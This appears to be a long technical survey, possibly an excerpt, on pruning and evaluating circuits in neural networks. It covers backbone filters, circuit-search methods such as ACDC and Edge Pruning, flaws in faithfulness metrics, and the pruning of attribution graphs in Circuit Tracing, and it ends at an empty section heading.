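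The metric backbone and the ultrametric backbone keep only edges that lie on a shortest path. *An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks* (Yassin, Haidar and colleagues, 2023) includes both in a software package with 20 extraction methods. The metric backbone measures a path by the sum of its distances, and the ultrametric backbone by its longest single step. Suppose A and B are 5 apart and each is 3 from C. The path through C has a total length of 6, so the metric backbone keeps the direct edge between A and B. The longest step on that path is only 3, so the ultrametric backbone removes the direct edge. Both methods treat any longer path as redundant, which makes sense for a traveler who needs only one path. In a neural network, signals from different paths add up, so removing the longer path changes the result.

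Most of these methods leave the user to choose the size of the backbone. *Fast nonparametric inference of network backbones for weighted graph sparsification* (Kirkley, 2024) derives the size from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows it to be transmitted in the fewest bits. The method divides the edges into a backbone and a remainder, records which edges belong to the backbone, and encodes the weights of each group separately. Specifying 10 backbone edges out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, so the division is worthwhile only if it saves more than that in encoding the weights. A global version makes one division for the whole network, and a local version makes one for each node.

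Kirkley's method removes an arbitrary choice, but it selects the backbone that best compresses a list of weights, and that backbone may be too small or too large to reproduce a behavior. If a thousand edges have equal weights, dividing them into two groups doesn't improve the compression, so this method also has no basis for picking out any of them.

### What neural networks would require

These filters assume weights that are zero or positive. In a neural network, positive and negative inputs can cancel, and *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021) points out that a node's total can then be zero, which leaves the shares undefined. Using absolute values avoids the division by zero, but the filter can then greatly change a node's net input. Suppose a node receives +10 over one edge and −0.01 over each of 900 others, for a net input of 1. The positive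 edge has 53 percent of the absolute total and passes, while each negative edge has 0.05 percent and fails, so the filtered node receives 10 instead of 1. Testing positive and negative edges separately wouldn't help, because the 900 negative edges are equal, so none stands out. A filter for neural graphs would need to check how much each node's net input has changed.

Direction is easier to handle, since the disparity filter already has a directed version, but the layout of a transformer produces awkward cases. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, the query, key and value inputs of a first-layer head each have only one source, the embedding. The filter can't compare a receiver's only incoming edge with others, so it keeps that edge only if it passes at the sender. The embedding has 445 outgoing edges in this graph, so the edge would need about 0.7 percent of their total weight to keep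 the head from losing its only signal.

Edges also change with the input. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) distinguishes a node's strength, computed from the weights alone, from a neuron's strength, which also depends on activations over a sample of inputs. A researcher can extract a separate backbone for every prompt, or average the edges over all prompts and extract one. Averaging hides edges that are strong on only a few prompts. If an edge supplies 30 percent of a node's input on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the others, its average share is 0.3 percent. At a node with 100 inputs, the threshold is about 3 percent, so the edge fails on average but would pass on the one prompt where it matters.

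The hardest requirement is that a circuit has to preserve a function. The disparity filter deliberately ignores differences in size between nodes, because airport researchers want to keep small airports in the network. In a circuit, a small node may be irrelevant to the behavior. For example, two nodes might each have ten incoming edges, with a total attribution of 100 at the first node and 0.01 at the second. At the first, an edge with a score of 15 has a 15 percent share and a p-value of 0.23, so it fails. At the second, an edge with a score of 0.004 has a 40 percent share and passes, even though the first edge is 3,750 times as strong. Unless the stronger edge passes at its sender, the filter drops it and keeps the weaker one.

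### Backbones of small classifiers

*Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining* (Livanos and Davidson, 2024) defines a "deep learning backbone" for a particular group of inputs, such as all the recordings that a network correctly classifies as birdsong. The backbone is a connected set of neurons that are often influential together on that group.

For each input, they scored every hidden neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the summed sizes of its weights, and listed the highest-scoring neurons. They then looked for combinations of neurons that recur across the lists, using techniques developed to find products that shoppers buy together. The search first looks for a connected set, with at least one neuron from every layer, that appears in all the lists. If there is none, it lowers the number of lists the set must appear in, one at a time, until it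 finds a set. It then adds the next most frequent patterns for as long as they improve a score that rewards covering the listed neurons and penalizes including rarely listed ones.

To test the backbones, Livanos and Davidson assigned each new input to the class whose backbone most resembled its activations. On birdsong detection, median accuracy was 78.5 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for the network itself. On a task with the faces of 12 people, it was 45 percent, compared with 60 percent for the network. The results show that the backbone neurons carry much of the information about the class. But the full network still computed all the activations, so the results don't show whether it would work without the other neurons. Testing that would require ablating them.

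The same study built separate backbones for correct and incorrect predictions. It flagged a prediction as a likely error if the activations resembled a typical mistake but not a typical correct prediction of that class. This caught nearly two-thirds of the birdsong network's errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of its correct answers. Reversing the flagged answers raised median accuracy to 91.3 percent. On faces, the method caught 21.4 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 12.1 percent of correct answers. For a network that is right 60 percent of the time, that means flagging about nine errors and seven correct answers in every 100 predictions. Livanos and Davidson found that acting on these flags would lower accuracy.

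The birdsong result is still a reason to extract backbones from errors as well as successes. If the network uses recognizably different sets of neurons when it fails than when it succeeds, a backbone based only on successes can miss what happens in the failures.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. For each prompt, it ranks the neurons by a gradient-based attribution score. It then looks for communities of neurons that repeatedly rank near the top together.

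### The untested transfer to transformers

No published study appears to have applied the disparity filter, the high-salience skeleton or the noise-corrected filter to transformer circuits or to attribution graphs such as those in *Circuit Tracing*, which researchers prune by cumulative influence. The closest work is *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), which maps the connections that a transformer's weights make possible. It scores each connection by how closely the directions one component writes to in the residual stream match the directions a later component reads from. GPT-2 small has 28,512 such connections between its heads, counting queries, keys and values separately.

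In Wang's results, the size of the backbone depends heavily on the definition of chance. When Wang used randomly rotated weights as the baseline, 47 percent of the connections were significantly strong, far too many for a useful backbone. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, which left 1,051 connections, or 3.7 percent. A standard clustering method then divided the heads into communities, one of which had 30 heads and included all five of the model's induction heads. Mean-ablating all 30 removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets of heads with the same number in each layer.

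Ablating only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8 percent. The other 25 heads had little effect individually but made up much of the difference, so ranking heads by their individual effects would have missed them. This is encouraging for methods that look at the structure of the whole graph. But Wang tested whether the community is necessary for copying, not whether the 1,051 connections are sufficient for it. The map also depends only on the weights, so it shows which connections are possible, not which ones a given prompt uses.

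Applying a backbone filter to transformer circuits is therefore a proposal, and it needs to be tested against another method at equal circuit size. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could score every edge on one set of IOI prompts and build two circuits of 325 edges each, or 1 percent of the graph. One would contain the edges with the highest attributions, and the other those with the lowest p-values under the disparity filter. The researcher would remove edges that do not lead to the output from both circuits and add replacements to bring each back to 325. Ablating all other edges on new prompts would then show which circuit stays closer to the full model in logit difference and KL divergence. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would check that the result does not depend on one choice of α.

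Random edges are a useful control, but they are easy to beat. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) uses this control for small sets of attention edges extracted from a single run of a model. A filter would also have to beat automated circuit discovery, which searches for edges whose removal changes the output, and rankings learned by training. On MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, the learned ranking in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored higher than both Integrated Gradients and Edge Pruning, an established method, on all 12 subtasks compared.

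The disparity filter is likely to do worse on average than ranking edges by attribution. If the effects of edges all had the same sign and added up, keeping the edges with the highest attributions would give the largest total for any number of edges. The filter could do better only where edges depend on one another. For example, a head might have one strong output and dozens of weaker inputs that all fall just below a global cut-off. Ranking by attribution would keep the output but cut every input, so the head would pass on a signal computed entirely from ablated values. The disparity filter would keep the head's main inputs if a few stood out from the others, but if the inputs were about equal, it would cut them too.

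Scores on the prompts where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name should be reported separately. Only about seven in every thousand prompts are like this, so a filter that preserved the model's behavior on them could still have no better an overall average than attribution ranking.

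## Faithfulness: does the retained circuit reproduce the model?

A circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the full model's when researchers ablate the rest of the model. Faithfulness is the standard test of a circuit, and most automated search methods also use it, or an approximation, to decide which edges to keep. A flaw in the measure therefore affects both which circuits researchers find and how they judge them.

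### Three ways to search for a circuit

ACDC (automated circuit discovery) tests edges one at a time. It starts with the full graph, works backward from the output, and replaces each edge's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If the change in output, usually measured by KL divergence, is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next one in the smaller graph. Testing every edge separately makes the search slow. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that writes code.

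EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted signals by the derivative of the output with respect to that signal, averaged over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. This is a rough version of the integral used for path contributions. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges. The method is fast, but it ignores how an edge's importance depends on which others remain.

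Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, learns which edges to keep. Each edge has a mask value *z* between 0 and 1, and the component at its end receives

*z* × (clean signal) + (1 − *z*) × (corrupted signal)

Edge Pruning trains a mask for each edge and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training pushes as many masks as possible to zero while keeping the output close to the full model's, and a final step rounds every mask to 0 or 1. On IOI prompts from 30 templates, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to match GPT-2 small equally well. In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found circuits for evaluating Boolean expressions that matched the full model's performance with about 1,550 edges, or 0.04 percent of the total.

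### A score that can exceed 1

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers usually rescale them:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, apply this formula to the logit difference. Suppose the full model's mean logit difference is 2, and it falls to −2 when every component carries signals from corrupted prompts. A circuit that reaches 1.6 has a faithfulness of

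(1.6 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)) = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it has the same mean logit difference as the full model. The IOI circuit's 87 percent is a simpler ratio, the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. In this example, that ratio would be 80 percent, because it doesn't subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference from the other two.

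If the circuit's logit difference were 2.8, its faithfulness would be 1.2, which is as far from matching the model as a score of 0.8. A circuit that scores above 1 favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, typically because it leaves out components that work against that answer. Dropping the negative name movers from the IOI circuit would have this effect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which extracted circuits for 16 story prompts from a small model, gives the same explanation for scores above 1. If the omitted components normally suppress a harmful answer, the circuit leaves out what keeps the model safe.

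Some definitions of faithfulness set only a lower limit. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and flattery in language models, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. The paper reports values above 100 percent as overshoot, but its rule as worded would accept a circuit at 150 percent.

### Scores across circuit sizes

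A method that ranks edges yields a whole series of circuits, from very small to the full graph. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the graph and plot the scores as a curve. To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, as the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explain. Two numbers summarize the curve:

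- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant score of 1. Zero is best.

Suppose one method's circuits score 0.7 at every size up to half of the graph and 1 after that. Its CPR is 0.85 and its CMD is 0.15. If a second method's circuits score 1.3 instead of 0.7, its CMD is also 0.15, but its CPR is 1.15. The overshoot raises CPR, which makes sense for someone looking for components that help with a task. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD when the goal is to explain everything the model does to produce a behavior, including behavior that nobody wants, as it usually is for questions about safety.

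*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly ranks strong negative components near the top will include them in its small circuits, which then score low. The low score is unfair to the method, since those components do matter. But it is accurate for the circuit, because a circuit with the negative components and too few of the supporting ones does not behave like the model.

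Both summaries also give little weight to circuits small enough for a person to study. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that going from 1 to 2 percent of the graph counts as much as going from 50 to 51 percent. The range below 1 percent therefore makes up a hundredth of the total area, while the range above 20 percent makes up four-fifths. They propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight. In one comparison, on subject-verb agreement in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CPR and CMD both ranked a method that recovered the behavior only at larger circuit sizes, and then overshot, above one that recovered it at smaller sizes. The new summary reversed that ranking.

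### How small a faithful circuit can be

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual neurons are poor units for circuits, as many researchers have assumed because one concept may be spread over many neurons. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from MLP neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, which the block's output matrix produces by mixing those activations.

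A better attribution method shrank the circuits further. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, and then needs only one backward pass. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness on average across four types of sentence. These are all MLP neurons, and they work together with attention heads that the test leaves running. The test set was small, with 40 held-out pairs of prompts for each type of sentence.

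A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have small circuits, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

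One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model produces. The circuit is very clear, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models.

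The pruning algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes with an average loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. This tests the circuit's performance, but does not require it to reach the answer in the same way as the full model or to make the same mistakes.

### The same circuit under different ablations

The IOI circuit's 87 percent comes from mean-ablating whole heads and sparing each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied such choices without changing the circuit:

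| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The score could be above 100 percent or below zero, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis ablates all the other edges. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent.

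The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100 percent. The ratios for each prompt are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

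Ablations can legitimately disagree about whether an edge belongs in the circuit. For example, one tiny transformer runs a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about each character's position. Replacing the edge's signal with zeros destroys this information and breaks the program, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the edge can be left out. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

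They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." If so, a circuit has no single correct score, and a score is incomplete unless the ablation is reported with it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several ablations side by side because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Other inputs and finer tests

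In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined how the choice of input words affects a circuit. They gave models a sequence of unrelated words, repeated its beginning, and asked for the word that came next the first time. The task is the same for rare and common words. Using ACDC, they extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with separate circuits for four ranges of word frequency and for a mixture of frequencies.

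The circuit changed with the words in the prompts, even when the new words were equally common. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits found with words from the same frequency range. Yet a circuit found on one sample performed almost exactly as well on another sample's prompts. A faithful circuit is therefore one of many subgraphs that can reproduce the behavior, and a high score is not enough to show that it is the model's mechanism.

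Circuits transferred less well between common and rare words. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain the difference. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and the difference did not recur consistently.

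The strictness of the test mattered far more. A strict test keeps only the edges in the circuit, while a looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues applied both to the edges that appeared under all five input conditions. The looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 percent to about 97 percent. Most earlier work on circuits used the looser test, which counts connections outside the circuit as part of it.

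Changing the sentence structure can also change the result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG extends, to build IOI circuits with 5 percent of GPT-2's edges. One circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it and −0.62 on a three-person version. The first score was already poor, but testing only on two-person prompts would have missed the further drop.

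The best search method also varies with the task. On the word-copying task, ACDC circuits were 88 to 96 percent accurate in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size were 2 to 15 percent accurate. In another comparison, on IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits matched the model's answers on 98 percent of prompts and ACDC circuits on 95 percent.

### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

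The IOI comparison comes from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), in which Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can at least identify the better of two circuits. They ran four search methods (ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges) on IOI and three other tasks with published circuits, up to 30 times each with different random seeds. All the circuits for a task were the same size.

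For each pair of circuits from the same method, Geng and colleagues made two measurements. They first calculated faithfulness as KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. They then counted how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, including prompts where the model was wrong. (One task, which requires a year later than a given one, used correct answers instead.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second measurement. The second measurement always used activations from other prompts as replacements, while the ablation behind the faithfulness score varied:

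| Method | Misranked pairs, replacement from another prompt | Average loss | Misranked pairs, replacement with zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is the difference in performance between the two circuits in a misranked pair. With replacements from other prompts, it averaged no more than two percentage points, so most of these mistakes were between circuits of similar quality. Some are probably noise, because each prompt was tested with three different replacements and a one-point gap can be just three answers out of 300. The two measurements can also disagree because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different top answer when two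 answers are nearly tied.

Neither explanation accounts for the larger failures. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping random components in and out of published ones. On the task about years, replacement with zeros misranked 53.4 percent of pairs of these circuits, and the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 points worse. Using logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence did not fix this. Among the circuits from the search methods, the worse circuit scored better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

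The proposed cause is context distortion, meaning that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A head that normally reads signals from 50 earlier components might now read three real signals and 47 replacements. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements, even if another circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs that had a gap of at least half a point and stayed misranked on new prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of these edges, then checked whether the selections that corrected the ranking also did so on new prompts. At least one did for 96 of the 100 pairs.

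The figure of 96 does not measure what share of all misrankings context distortion causes, because the cases were chosen for their persistence. It is also weaker evidence because each case had many chances to succeed, and some selections restored 80 percent of the eligible parts of the network, which leaves little of the original ablation. The 60 cases that needed only about 5 percent of those parts restored are stronger evidence. In a typical one, restoring 17 excluded edges into a single component reversed the ranking.

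### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

The circuits of weight-sparse models are easy to read, which makes it easier to see when they are wrong. A replication on three simple English tasks confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than an ordinary model. In one task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, the pruned circuit gave the right answers by a method that the full model did not use. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because its remaining components barely responded to anything except names.

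In a second task, each sentence had two people, and the pronoun had to match the gender of the first. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender sentences. Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.

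One reply is that a search through enough combinations will always find something that works, so success on a nonsense task does not discredit the circuits found for real ones. The replication also replaced activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages (mean ablation). Using zeros gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. For full confidence, they would want a form of causal scrubbing, which swaps signals between inputs that are equivalent under the explanation and checks that the output stays the same.

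Their best evidence is a prediction about the intact model. One of their circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it add one bracket too many, as the circuit implied. These tests support that particular circuit much better than a low loss does, because they test the full model on inputs that weren't used in the pruning.

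### What "90 percent faithful" means

A faithfulness of 90 percent means that, on a particular set of prompts and with a particular ablation, the circuit recovers 90 percent of the average effect lost when everything is ablated. The components left out of the circuit can still have strong effects, because those effects can cancel each other out. The score also doesn't establish that the intact model depends on the circuit, since, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, other components may compensate if the circuit is removed.

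A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 also need not behave like the model on 90 percent of prompts. In the earlier example, the full model's logit difference averages 2 and the circuit's averages 1.6, which gives a faithfulness of 0.9. The circuit could reach that average with a difference of 1.6 on every prompt, always choosing the right name. It could also match the model exactly on 90 percent of prompts and have a difference of −2 on the rest, favoring the wrong name as strongly as the model, on average, favors the right one.

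## Attribution graphs: what pruning keeps in large language models

An attribution graph shows which parts of a model influenced which others as it produced one output token for a single prompt, whereas a circuit usually describes how a model handles one task across many prompts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built each graph from a more readable substitute for the model, then pruned all but the most influential nodes and edges.

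### A readable substitute for the MLP blocks

One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It has millions of units, called features, but only a small number are active at any token, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as the word "digital". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later layer. In the simpler per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to its own layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalizes using many features at once.

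The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 of which were active at each token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, 30 million features still left an error of 21.7 percent. When the transcoder replaced the research model's MLP blocks, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test passages. The researchers had picked passages where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so this figure doesn't show how well the substitute reproduces the original's mistakes.

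To get closer to the real model, the researchers build a corrected substitute for each prompt. For each MLP block, they calculate the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze each head's attention pattern (how much it attends to each token) and the scaling factors in layer normalization at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

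Freezing these values makes the features' effects on one another linear. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. The contributions come from the prompt's tokens, active features, and error nodes, which carry the differences that the researchers added back. Each layer and token position has one error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches an error node.

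For example, the research model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote its word's first letter, and all three meet at features that promote "DAG".

### Adding up influence over all paths

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output through every path. They first replace all edge weights with their absolute values, then divide each by the total entering its target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix *A*. Its square, *A*², contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, *A*³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total is

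*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore covers all the paths without listing any of them.

For example, a graph might have a token T, a feature F and an output L, with T supplying all of F's input. If L receives 3 directly from T and 1 from F, their shares of L's input are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Connection | *A* (direct) | *A*² (two steps) | *B* (total influence) |
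|---|---|---|---|
| T to F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F to L | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| T to L | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Now suppose that F lowers the output by 3 instead of raising it by 1. T's two paths cancel, so its net effect is zero. Yet T still has an influence of 1, and F's influence rises to 0.5, just as if both paths had raised the output by 3. Because influence ignores sign, pruning is likely to keep both paths, but a node's influence doesn't show whether the node helps or hinders the answer. *Circuit Tracing* also mentions a variant that sets negative weights to zero. In this example, that variant would give F no influence, and pruning would remove the only node that lowers the output.

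Some cancellation happens before the absolute values are taken, because an edge's weight sums the contributions of every route between two features through attention heads and the residual stream, with their signs. If two heads carry equal and opposite signals, the edge has a weight of zero and disappears from the graph.

### Two scores for what the features miss

Two scores measure how much of the influence does not pass through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which proposes a new transcoder, calls the first score global and the second local.

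The difference matters most for long paths. Suppose a token influences the output through a chain of three features, and the features and the output each get 80 percent of their input from the previous node and 20 percent from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.8, but only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the influence on the output traces back to the token.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone":

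| Transcoder | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two transcoders miss about the same amount at each step, but the per-layer one's paths take more steps. On another prompt, paths had an average length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores.

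The shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model's computation. On a prompt about capitals, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Its graph also omitted an interaction in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then strengthen each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. A transcoder can therefore get a better replacement score by skipping steps that the model computes.

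### What survives pruning

By default, pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80 percent of the total influence on the output, then the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. These thresholds have become standard, although Ameisen and colleagues call them arbitrary. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* has the same defaults, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them after limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

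The trade-off is visible on a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Here pruned nodes count as errors, so the score falls as the graph shrinks:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph scores 0.58 with 27 nodes, while the largest has 99 more nodes than the second largest but scores only 0.04 higher. This concentration makes sparse explanations attractive, but in the default graph, 30 percent of the influence-weighted input comes from sources the graph doesn't identify.

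Ameisen and colleagues compute these scores from the graph's own edge weights. They don't ablate the pruned nodes to see whether the model still gives its answer, so the scores don't measure the circuit's faithfulness. Most readers see an even smaller diagram, with a handful of boxes that each stand for a group of features. The researchers chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that marks a prompt as a math problem.

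Attribution graphs of long texts are harder to reduce. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing to complying and finally to producing degenerate text. Although each node covered a whole turn instead of one token, pruning at the default thresholds left about 1,300 of 7,239 nodes and 110,000 of 10.4 million edges. The researchers then picked out a chain of features by hand.

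### How much the graph depends on the threshold

Because pruning thresholds may be arbitrary, Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same graphs at several settings and recorded how often each edge remained. The graphs came from two small models prompted for simple facts. With three settings, only 2.5 percent of the edges that appeared at any setting (625 edges) survived at all of them, while 73 percent appeared in fewer than half of the graphs. The 625 edges still held about 78 percent of the full graph's edge weight.

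These figures exaggerate the instability because each setting was stricter than the last in both thresholds, so the edges that survived all three were those that survived the strictest. Parekh therefore also ran a harder test, which paired strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse. Across nine such settings, two graphs of the same prompt shared on average only about a third of the edges that appeared in either. The edges common to all nine still held 81 percent of the weight in a two-billion-parameter model and 89 percent in a one-billion-parameter model.

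The heaviest edges thus usually survive whatever the threshold, but whether most of the others survive depends on which threshold is chosen. An edge's weight is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the output. When Parekh replaced the signals at the stable core's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer, the output moved 57 percent as far as when he did so at every node found at any setting. Replacing the signals at an equal number of random nodes moved it 20 percent as far. The correlation between an edge's stability and an approximate measure of its ablation effect was only 0.29, so an edge that survives every threshold is not necessarily important to the model.

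### Checks against the real model

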